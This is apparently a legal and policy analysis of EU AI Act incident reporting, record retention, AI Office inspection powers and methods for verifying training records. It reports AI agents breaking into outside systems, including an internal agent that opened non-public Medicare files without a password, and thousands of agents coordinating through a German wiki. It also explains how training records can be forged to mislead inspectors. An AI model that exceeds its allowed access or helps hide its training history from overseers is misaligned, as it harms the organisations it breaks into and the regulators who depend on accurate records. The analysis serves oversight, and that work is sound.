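The company must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for release has been seriously weakened. These grounds could include an incident or new tools that make the model more capable. If the company deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. Otherwise it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the company can show that the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The company must send each update to the AI Office within five business days of the update's approval, though the 15-day delay is available here too.

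Every update comes with a dated changelog that explains what the company changed and why. An inspector can use it to reconstruct what the company believed at a given time. The company publishes only shortened versions of the Framework and the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove commercially sensitive material from them.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights. It has ten days to report a death, and fifteen to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was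 involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The Code allows for exceptional circumstances but does not define them.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the company's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep the documentation for at least five years. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* remarks that one would expect the template to have a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.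 Without one, it is harder to check whether a company met its deadlines.

### What the company does not have to keep

The table sorts these records by whether the AI Office receives them automatically. "Not required" means that neither chapter requires the company to keep the record, though it may choose to.

| Status | Record | Deadline or retention |
|---|---|---|
| Sent or published unasked | Article 52 notification | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will |
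| Sent or published unasked | Safety and Security Framework and updates | Five business days after approval |
| Sent or published unasked | Public summary of training content | At release; August 2027 for older models |
| Sent or published unasked | Model Report, with five samples per relevant evaluation and available external reports | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
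| Sent or published unasked | Model Report updates | Five business days after approval, with the same possible delay |
| Sent or published unasked | Serious-incident reports | Two to 15 days after awareness, then every four weeks; final report 60 days after resolution |
| Kept and given on request | Model Documentation Form | Earlier versions kept until ten years after release |
| Kept and given on request | Detailed descriptions of architecture, evaluations and safety measures | At least ten years after release |
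| Kept and given on request | Further random samples from evaluations | No period stated |
| Kept and given on request | Key risk decisions and Framework reviews | No clear period |
| Kept and given on request | Incident documentation | At least five years |
| Not required | Full training logs | None |
| Not required | Checkpoints | None |
| Not required | Complete set of test transcripts | None |
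| Not required | Copies of the training data and code | None |

Placing training logs and checkpoints in the last group needs justification, because the Code never says that a company may discard its logs. Training logs record how a run progressed, and checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during it. The form requires totals and descriptions of the training, but neither of these. The closest requirement is a security rule that a company keep a register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights. An official could use that register to find out which checkpoints survive. But the security duties for a model end once the company has published its weights or "securely deleted" them, so the drafters evidently expected companies to delete some.

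The Code is less clear about test transcripts. A company that must supply more samples on request has to keep some transcripts, at least for a while, because rerunning the test would not reproduce the ones behind its reported score. The Code does not specify how many to keep or for how long. A reasonable reading is that the company must keep a fair sample for as long as the AI Office might ask for it, and may discard the rest.

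The Code's recital on incidents warns that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a company notices that anything went wrong. The Code therefore requires companies to track relevant information in advance, but only for serious incidents, and the company decides what is relevant.

Large developers keep far more than the Code requires. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI was using its models to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents in which its agents had misbehaved. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic told the same inquiry it had searched "hundreds of millions of transcripts". An inspector that autumn would probably have found plenty of raw records. But the companies kept those records because they found them useful,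 and a company that expected inspections could decide to delete them sooner.

### Testing the clocks on the Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows why such records matter. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, says that the agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It got the server to follow its instructions without a password and opened non-public files.

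OpenAI found out only in August, while reviewing old training and evaluation runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and the tabled documents show that the security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day.

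If the portal had belonged to an EU country's health service, then on the Code's wording, the five-day limit for cyberattacks would have run from OpenAI's discovery in August. The initial report would have been due on 16 or 17 August, so a report on 10 September would have been more than three weeks late. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Australian inquiry that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first. The Code leaves little room for that excuse, because an initial report contains what the company knows and notes what it doesn't. OpenAI has since moved faster, alerting the New South Wales government to a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC.

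The report would have gone to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The Code sets no deadline for telling the victim, so the health service might still have had to wait until September to be told, unless an official stepped in or another law required earlier notice.

OpenAI would have had two defences against a charge of missing the deadline. The first is that the incident was not "serious". OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) paraphrases the Act's definition as covering death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches to that list, but under its glossary the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. On a strict reading, then, the five-day limit applies only to breaches that also cause one of the harms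 in the Act. The better reading is that a serious cyberattack must be reported regardless, because the drafters would not otherwise have given cyberattacks their own deadline. That still leaves open whether this one was serious enough. OpenAI said that the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

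The second defence is stronger. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the agent ran on an unreleased model, so it may fall under the Act's exemption for research before release (IAPP, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*). However, recital 115 of the Act says that providers should report serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*), and the Code's duty covers a model's entire life. A recital helps interpret a law but cannot create a duty that its articles exclude. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, a Commission official believes the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. A breach of a European health portal would fit that description better than the Australian one. Herbosch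 (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

A careful signatory would therefore have filed by 16 August, though one that waited would have had a reasonable legal case. OpenAI's reporting in Europe has been mixed. It notified the Commission of the Hugging Face attack in July, and it filed a report after thousands of its agents used a German wiki as a noticeboard. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) says that the Commission declined to reveal when that report arrived, so outsiders can't tell whether it was on time. OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv asked the Commission in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026).

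Even a strict deadline would not have covered the 54 days between the breach and its discovery. The Code obliges companies to look for incidents, but the deadline starts only when they find one. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed if OpenAI had not sent its email, and OpenAI knew of the breach only because it still had records from June. Those records would also help to establish what the agent saw. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence the agent had accessed credentials, but Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent did consult some. That is a single account and may be wrong, but an official could check it against the agent's transcript. If OpenAI had deleted its June transcripts in July, before anyone knew of the breach, it would have broken no clear rule in the Code,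 and the five-day deadline might never have started.

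## What the AI Office may demand, test and enter

The company keeps the transcripts that could settle a dispute like the one over the Medicare agent until someone with the right to see them asks. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act allow the Commission to demand information, test a model and require changes, and a regulation of July 2026 sets out the procedure for tests and fines. None of these texts mentions training logs or allows officials to enter a model developer's premises.

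### From dialogue to recall

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before each of these steps but doesn't have to, so a provider can't delay a demand by insisting on talks. Talks before an evaluation have a set agenda, which covers the provider's internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk.

The Commission can request information without suspecting wrongdoing. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it may ask for the documentation providers must draw up and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may send the reply, but the provider remains responsible for its contents. The scientific panel, a group of independent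 experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its own work.

Testing a model requires more justification. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds, and the AI Office must first consult the AI Board in either case. It may evaluate any general-purpose model to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, which implies that it has already requested information. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level. An alert from the scientific panel is the typical reason, but the wording doesn't require one.

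Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its general duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, so an alarming document isn't enough. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools but points out that a provider can say it has shut down one model and moved to another (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

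Article 94 gives providers the protections in the EU's general market surveillance rules. An authority must state the exact grounds for any measure. Before taking it, the authority must also give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The provider can then ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

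### What the July regulation adds

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the European Commission's powers began. It is the final version of the draft that the Future of Life Institute and CCIA Europe argued over in April.

An evaluation under the regulation begins with a decision that states what the provider must give access to, by what technical means and by when. The decision may set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection, which should stop a provider from obstructing the tests with a slow one. The list of possible access is expressly open-ended and keeps what the draft contained, including source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Officials may also ask to inspect and modify the "system state" while they interact with the model. The regulation doesn't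 define this term, but it presumably covers the values the model computes while producing an answer.

The Commission also retains the power to have the provider switch off logging of the officials' access, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. The provider would then lack its own record of what the officials did. If the results later support a fine, the provider will depend on the Commission's file to contest them, and it can see that file only after it receives the preliminary findings.

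The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider their ties to any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and each expert must declare their interests. A provider may send reasoned observations about an expert's suitability. Few will be strong enough for the Commission to dismiss the expert, because they must "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

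Interim measures are the regulation's strongest tool. Before it opens proceedings for a fine, the Commission may order urgent measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence must point to an infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding).

In a case that could end in a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with secrets removed. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can read the unredacted file, though the Commission may still withhold a document in exceptional circumstances. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it learns that its decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, such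 as a false training record.

The Commission can fine conduct for up to five years after it ends, and each request for information restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years. The ten-year maximum roughly matches the Code's retention period for technical documentation, but training logs have no such period, so they could be gone soon after a case begins.

### Where training records fit

The access list doesn't mention training data, training logs or the machines used for training. Whether officials can access those during an evaluation depends mostly on how a court would interpret the wording about employees.

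The case for a broad reading starts with the purpose of the evaluation, which includes assessing whether the provider has met its duty to document how it trained and tested the model. Officials can hardly assess that from the finished model alone. The company's engineers read training logs as part of their work, so if officials may have the access that employees have, and the list is open-ended, the logs seem to fall within it. Article 92 also requires providers to "supply the information requested", which would be odd if an evaluation involved only running the model.

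The narrow reading relies on the wording of Article 92 and the regulation, which both give access to "the general-purpose AI model". A log is a record about a model, not a part of it. The regulation obliges the provider to open "all the elements" of the model needed for the evaluation. On this view, the words about employees describe how deeply officials may look into the model, not everything a member of staff can open, which would include the company's payroll. Article 74(12) of the Act gives authorities access to the training, validation and testing data sets of high-risk AI systems, so the legislators could have included training data in Article 92 too, but they did not.

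The narrow reading is somewhat better for data and logs. It is weaker for training code, because Article 92 refers to source code without limiting it to the code that runs the finished model. A court would probably let officials read the scripts that controlled a training run, even if it denied them the run's logs.

Article 91 is the safer basis for requesting the logs themselves. It covers "any additional information", which is very broad, and the real limit is the word "necessary". In competition cases, where the same word applies, EU courts generally accept a request if the Commission could reasonably suppose that the information would help it decide whether a suspected breach occurred. They are stricter about requiring the Commission to explain its requests. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled requests to HeidelbergCement and other cement makers because the Commission had asked for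 enormous amounts of data without making clear what it suspected.

Article 91 requires a purpose, though not a suspicion, so the same lesson applies. A demand for all training logs since 2024 would invite a challenge, but a provider would find it hard to resist a demand for the computation log of one named run, made to check the total it reported for that run. Officials can use the company's register of unreleased weights to make their demands specific.

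The drawback of Article 91 is that the company decides which folders to search and which version of a file to copy, and officials see only what it sends. If the training log has gaps or no longer exists, the information is "insufficient" and the AI Office may evaluate the model, but this is a poor substitute because testing a model can't recover its training log. Articles 91 to 93 also don't empower the AI Office to order a company to preserve its records. A request presumably forbids the company from destroying whatever the request covers, but only from the day the company receives it.

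### Whether officials may enter

The Commission has long experience of surprise inspections. Regulation 1/2003, the main procedural law for EU competition cases, allows its officials to enter company premises, examine and copy records, seal rooms and question staff. They can also search directors' homes with a judge's permission. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over very large online platforms, and allows it to demand explanations of algorithms and data handling during an inspection.

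Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission no power to enter the premises of general-purpose model providers. The regulation's reference to hosting infrastructure might lead to a visit to a data centre, but only if the provider agreed. If it refused, the Commission could seek a fine but could not call the police. A court is unlikely to read a power of entry into the Act, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for any search of business premises, and the legislators had two examples of such a power to copy when they wrote the Act.

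In 2026 the Digital Omnibus inserted *Article 75a*, which gives the AI Office inspection powers for AI systems rather than models. It applies to the systems that the Office supervises under Article 75(1), including those that a provider builds on its own model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy books and data, ask staff for explanations and record the answers, and seal rooms and records. If the company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the judge may check that the search is not arbitrary or excessive but may not question whether the investigation is needed.

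This power gives officials limited access to a model developer's offices. An inspection must serve the tasks in the Act's section on enforcement for AI systems. A separate section covers the supervision of models, so officials can't enter merely to check a Model Report. But they may examine any data "relevant to the execution of their tasks". That could include training records, because whether a system complies can depend on how the company trained the underlying model.

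The best example comes from the Digital Omnibus, in which the European Parliament and Council banned AI systems that generate intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. If this isn't a system's intended purpose, one part of the test is whether its "design, training, architecture, capabilities" or user-facing functions make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result. An official investigating an image generator would therefore have good reason to examine the underlying model's training data. The postponed rules for high-risk systems include detailed requirements for training data, so officials will have more such reasons once those rules apply.

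Suppose officials on such a visit copy a training log that contradicts the computation total in the provider's technical file. Article 75a restricts the use of information from an inspection to "the purpose of this Regulation". That covers the whole AI Act, including its chapter on models, so the Commission could use the log against the company as a model provider. Competition law is stricter, since the Commission may use what it finds only for the purpose of that inspection, although an accidental discovery can justify a new investigation.

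The company would still have a defence if the visit was a pretext. Article 75a requires officials to tell the provider the subject and purpose of the investigation. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two inspections of Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, because the Commission had briefed its officials about a separate suspicion that its inspection order did not mention. The same AI Office supervises models and systems, so a provider will be quick to allege something similar. Officials who find a useful log would be wise to request it again under Article 91. They would then have a copy with an independent legal basis, and the company could be fined if it altered the log.

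Article 75a also fills the gap on preservation, again only for systems. The AI Office may order a company to retain all data and documents it considers necessary to assess compliance with the Act. An order to a chatbot's maker could cover the training records of the model inside it, if officials can show that the chatbot's own compliance depends on those records. Where deletion is a concern, this power may matter more than the power of entry.

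### Records outside the EU

Most companies with the largest models keep their engineers and main computing sites in the United States. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) confirms that the Act applies to them anyway. A provider must therefore supply a training log requested under Article 91 whether it is stored in Texas or Paris. If the provider refuses to hand over a log in Texas, the Commission can fine the company or restrict its model in Europe, but it can't send anyone to fetch the log.

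Article 75a limits entry to premises "located in the Union", but its power to examine data has no territorial limit and applies "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored". If an employee in Dublin can open a file on a server in California, officials in the Dublin office can reasonably ask to see it. A dispute under another law, on foreign subsidies, gives this reading some support. In 2024 the Commission inspected the Polish and Dutch offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded staff mailboxes stored in China. Nuctech asked the EU's General Court to suspend the demand, and the court's president refused. The ruling was interim and concerned emails, not training systems.

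A right to enter a developer's European offices would be of little use if the developer gave staff there no access to its training systems. It might do this for legitimate security reasons. An inspector in Dublin would then find lawyers, salespeople and perhaps some researchers, but little on their computers that shows how the company trained its model.

### Whether the regulation goes further than the Act

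The Commission adopted the July regulation under powers that the AI Act delegates to it for "detailed arrangements". In EU law, a measure of this kind can fill in a statute's details but can't add to its essential content. CCIA Europe argued in April that the draft added to the Act's essential content in three places, and a provider can raise the same argument in court when the Commission first applies one of the disputed rules to it.

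The objection to the access list is the weakest. CCIA Europe contrasted the list with Article 92(3), which it quoted as allowing access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools", but it left out the words that follow, "including source code". Source code is among a developer's most closely held secrets, so it is hard to argue that the legislators meant only the kind of access customers get. Weights and system state are natural examples of "further" means. The words about employees are easier to challenge, particularly if the Commission uses them to obtain things that are not part of a model. CCIA Europe is right that the Act limits officials to data that are strictly necessary, but that is a reason to challenge an excessive demand, not the list itself.

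On logging, CCIA Europe pointed to the provider's duty under Article 55 to protect a systemic-risk model against intruders. An implementing regulation can't suspend that duty, but the final rule on switching off logs need not conflict with it, because the rule covers only logs of the Commission's own access and applies only where necessary. The rule therefore seems lawful, though the Commission could apply it unlawfully. For example, an order to switch off a particular log would be hard to defend if the company showed that doing so would leave its weights unprotected and that the controlled environment CCIA Europe proposed would keep the officials' work equally private.

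The objection to interim measures is much stronger. The Act does not mention interim measures against general-purpose models. The July regulation relies on Articles 92(6) and 101(6), which concern the arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, not orders that keep a model off the market. In competition law and the Digital Services Act, the legislation itself grants the equivalent power, in terms very similar to the regulation's. This suggests that the Commission borrowed the wording without having the same authority.

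Article 93 already allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and the procedural rules that apply through Article 94 let it skip the hearing in an emergency, so it could argue that an interim measure is just an urgent use of that power. It could also cite *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force didn't mention them, because its power to end infringements would otherwise have been ineffective. Courts might uphold the new rule on the same reasoning, but they have become more careful about implied powers, and legislators have had decades to learn to write this one down. In an emergency, the Commission would be safer acting under Article 93 directly.

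The reference to Article 94 also weakens CCIA Europe's complaint that the draft gave providers no right to be heard on interim measures. The association wanted the Commission to add the right in Article 18(3) of the market surveillance rules, but Article 94 of the AI Act already applies Article 18 to model providers. If a case is too urgent for a hearing beforehand, the provider must receive one as soon as possible afterwards.

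The Commission accepted few of the association's requests in full. The table compares the main ones with the final text.

| What CCIA Europe wanted | Final regulation | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Model access only as a last resort, preferably by API | Access must suit the objectives of the evaluation; no order of preference | No |
| No access at the level of employees | Kept, in an open-ended list | No |
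| No power to disable logging | Kept, "to the extent necessary" | In part |
| No interim measures, or only against a "direct and immediate" risk | Kept, for urgent risks of serious damage | No |
| At least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, not 14 days | 21 days, with extensions on reasoned request | In part |
| A formal way to object to an expert | Reasoned observations, with a high bar for dismissal | In part |
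| Compulsory, verified security protocols for experts | Commission must "take into account and assess" them; experts must maintain them | In part |
| No direct appointments from the scientific panel | Kept | No |
| A say in how live data reach the Commission | Commission "may invite" proposals | In part |

The limit on the logging rule may already have been in the draft, though neither CCIA Europe nor Uuk mentioned it in describing that text. Uuk also got only some of what he asked for. He had complained that experts didn't have to declare their interests, and now they do. The final text also includes the power he wanted to dismiss experts who lose their independence. But the Commission left out his proposed one-year ban on industry jobs, and it still allows interim measures only before proceedings open. He rightly called that limit arbitrary, because a model doesn't become less dangerous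 when a case begins.

### Models that nobody has released

The AI Office can use these powers only if the Act applies to the model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It also reported that the case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The doubt comes from Article 2(8), which exempts research and testing before release.

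The Commission's statements about when the rules apply are hard to reconcile. In September it told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". In October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules would not apply during testing, only once an escaped model affects the EU market. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market.

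The two statements are consistent if they concern different models. A company that sells a model in the EU must answer for that model's whole history, including the months before release. The technical file under Article 53 has to describe training and testing that all took place before the model went on sale, so the exemption can't sensibly protect the records behind it. The Commission can therefore ask for a released model's pre-release logs and evaluation reports, and a provider that refused would have a weak case.

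The Act is much harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale. It defines a provider partly as someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of business, and an agent that breaks into a server is not supplying anything. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions". The official's theory that an effect on the EU market is enough is sensible policy but hard to find in the text.

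Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues for a wider reading, in which the Act could apply once a company deploys an AI system internally or once people in the EU use the system's output. A developer in San Francisco might then come under the Act when its staff in the EU work with the results of an internal agent. Apollo Research cites Article 2(8) in support, because the exemption ends when a company puts a system into service as well as when it sells one. The argument is more persuasive for AI systems than for models, because the duties to evaluate a model and report incidents fall on providers of systemic-risk models, and Article 2 covers those providers only when they place a model on the market.

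Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose. That definition does not seem to cover the agent's break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody planned, even though it happened on the internet.

The Commission's best argument comes from its July 2025 guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether before or after release. If an internal agent runs on an unreleased version of a model that the company already sells, the Commission can argue that the model is on the market and the duties apply. The notification rule in Article 52 supports this reading, since it can require a company to report a model months before release. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the argument fails for an agent built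 on a new pre-training run. An official would need training records to tell whether the agent came from a new run, and the company could refuse to supply them, arguing that the Act doesn't apply.

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about half a year before releasing it to the public, and a company may keep its most capable model for its own researchers for longer, or indefinitely. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that in early November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The second question fits the official's theory that the Act applies when there is an effect in Europe. Henna Virkkunen told reporters that companies must always report such incidents and that the Commission could also open investigations. If a company contests either point, a court will have to decide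 how far the exemption goes.

Even if the Commission won a ruling, it would have few remedies. The restrictions, withdrawals and recalls in Article 93 all concern the market, where a company that uses a model only in its own laboratory has nothing to recall. Pandit suggested that regulators could instead restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes the safety problem. That would be a measure to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can request such measures only after evaluating the model. The developer would probably contest the evaluation first.

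## Checking training records against the training run

If a company hands over its documentation form, logs and checkpoints, the AI Office must then decide whether to trust them. The records may contradict one another. Even consistent records may come from a different model than the one on sale, or omit part of what the company did to the model. Officials need different evidence for each problem, and omissions are by far the hardest to find.

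### Adding up the computation

Contradictions are the easiest problems to look for, because arithmetic is often enough. For most large language models, the number of operations used in training is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads). For each parameter, reading one token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

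A company might declare 2 × 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens. The rule gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold for systemic risk. The company also says that it trained the model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, about that of an Nvidia H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this example assumes that they achieve 40 per cent of the peak. The cluster would deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second and need about 35 days for the declared training run. If the data centre's records show that the cluster worked on the model for 60 days, it could have supplied about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company would have to explain the difference of about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

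*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists agreement between the two methods as one way to verify a declared total. The Commission's guidelines let a provider use either method, with a 30 per cent margin of error, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. An official who wants to compare the two will therefore often have to ask for the inputs to the second. For a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the margin is 0.36 × 10^25, which is enough to move this model below the threshold and far more than the rounding in the documentation form.

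The gap in the example is well outside the margin, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied. The company might say that its chips achieved only 23 per cent of their peak, which would account for all 60 days. It might also say that faults forced it to repeat parts of the run, or that another team borrowed the cluster. An inspector could check each answer against other records. Training software normally logs how many tokens it processes per second, and the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, lists who used them and when.

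The rule of six works well for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text and the company knows how many tokens it used. But it undercounts the computation in reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the company may throw away most of the attempts. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it learns from, the total is 26 operations per parameter for each token learned, not six. The hardware method also becomes unreliable at converting chip-days into FLOP, because chips usually run far below their peak when they generate text.

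Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote, causes a similar problem. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the guidelines count the computation spent on generating it. But the AI Office can't tell from the number of tokens in the finished dataset how large the other model was or how many drafts the company rejected. Erben and colleagues warn that such methods have weakened the link between pre-training computation and what a model can do. They also found that, among the developers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it divided its computation. The AI Office can check the arithmetic best for pre-training, which explains less and less about the finished model.

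### Replaying the run

A company could submit the records of a different, less risky model and still pass every arithmetic check. To connect records to a particular set of weights, officials need evidence that is hard to produce without doing the training. Researchers have mostly looked for this evidence in the checkpoints that companies save during training.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic method as a way to settle disputes over stolen models. Training is a long series of steps, and in each, the program reads a batch of data and slightly adjusts the model's weights. The trainer saves the weights as a checkpoint at regular intervals and records the data and settings used in each step. If the data are private, the trainer publishes hashes, or fingerprints, of them. A checker later loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps on the same data,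 and compares the result with the next checkpoint. A close match supports that segment of the record.

The match is never exact, because chips round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on two small image-recognition networks, each trained on 50,000 pictures. When they replayed a single step, the result differed from the original by about a thousandth of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the smaller network's whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the difference grew to about 95 per cent of that distance. Forcing the software to calculate in a fixed order reduced the difference to 57 per cent, but also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. So even an inspector with an unlimited budget couldn't verify a model just by retraining it, and the segments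 have to be short enough that these differences don't build up.

Later work contradicted Jia and colleagues' further claim that forging such a record would take at least as much work as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents forgeries that take a fraction of the computation earlier ones did, and concludes that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of how deep learning works. The two main tricks are to choose "random" starting weights that already lie close to the finished model, and to alter or reorder the data so that each step moves the weights where the forger wants them.

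In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) extended the method from ownership disputes to regulation and pointed out that a regulator faces a harder opponent than a court dealing with a model thief. The company knows the true training history, so it can edit the real record instead of inventing one, and it may be willing to spend more than the original run cost to hide a violation.

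Shavit proposed collecting evidence before the company knows what it will need to forge. Software built into each chip would interrupt it at random moments, copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the company would have to produce a training record that leads to the hashed weights. The company could replay the training on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors would learn the result without seeing the data. Shavit calculated that, for a company with 100,000 H100 chips, about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run 13 times as large would take only 60 inspections a year. These numbers of inspections are manageable, but the chips must first have the logging software, and somebody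 has to know who owns them.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes tests that need less computation and no special chips. The tests block both of the forgers' tricks by having the trainer hash the whole dataset and use the hash to generate the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data later would completely change the order, so the trainer can no longer adjust the data to reach particular final weights.

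Their other test uses the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on better than comparable text it has never seen, an advantage that fades as training continues. If a company claims to have used certain articles between its eighth and ninth checkpoints, the ninth should predict them noticeably better than the eighth. The inspector has to run the model but not train it. Choi and colleagues tested 1 per cent of the data, which took 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training. For the model in the example above, that would take 1,000 chips four or five days.

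The researchers tried this on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published checkpoints of the Pythia models, the largest of which has a billion parameters. The tests detected a training history assembled from two different runs, and checkpoints made by averaging others. They also flagged segments in which the trainer had skipped some of the data it claimed to have used, even when it was only 5 per cent. The memory effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training.

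### How many segments to replay

When the tests that need little computation leave doubt, an inspector has to replay segments. If a fraction f of the segments is false and the inspector replays k of them at random, the chance of selecting at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 1 per cent of segments false, 100 replays give a 63 per cent chance and 300 give 95 per cent.

These numbers depend on the proportion of false segments, not the size of the model, which keeps the amount of computation reasonable. If the company in the example divided its run into 10,000 segments, 300 replays would use 3 per cent of the original computation, or about a day on the same cluster. Storage is the bigger burden. A checkpoint that training can resume from needs roughly 12 bytes per parameter, so each one would take up 2.4 terabytes and the full set 24 petabytes. OpenAI was searching about twice that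 much data for misbehaving agents in autumn 2026.

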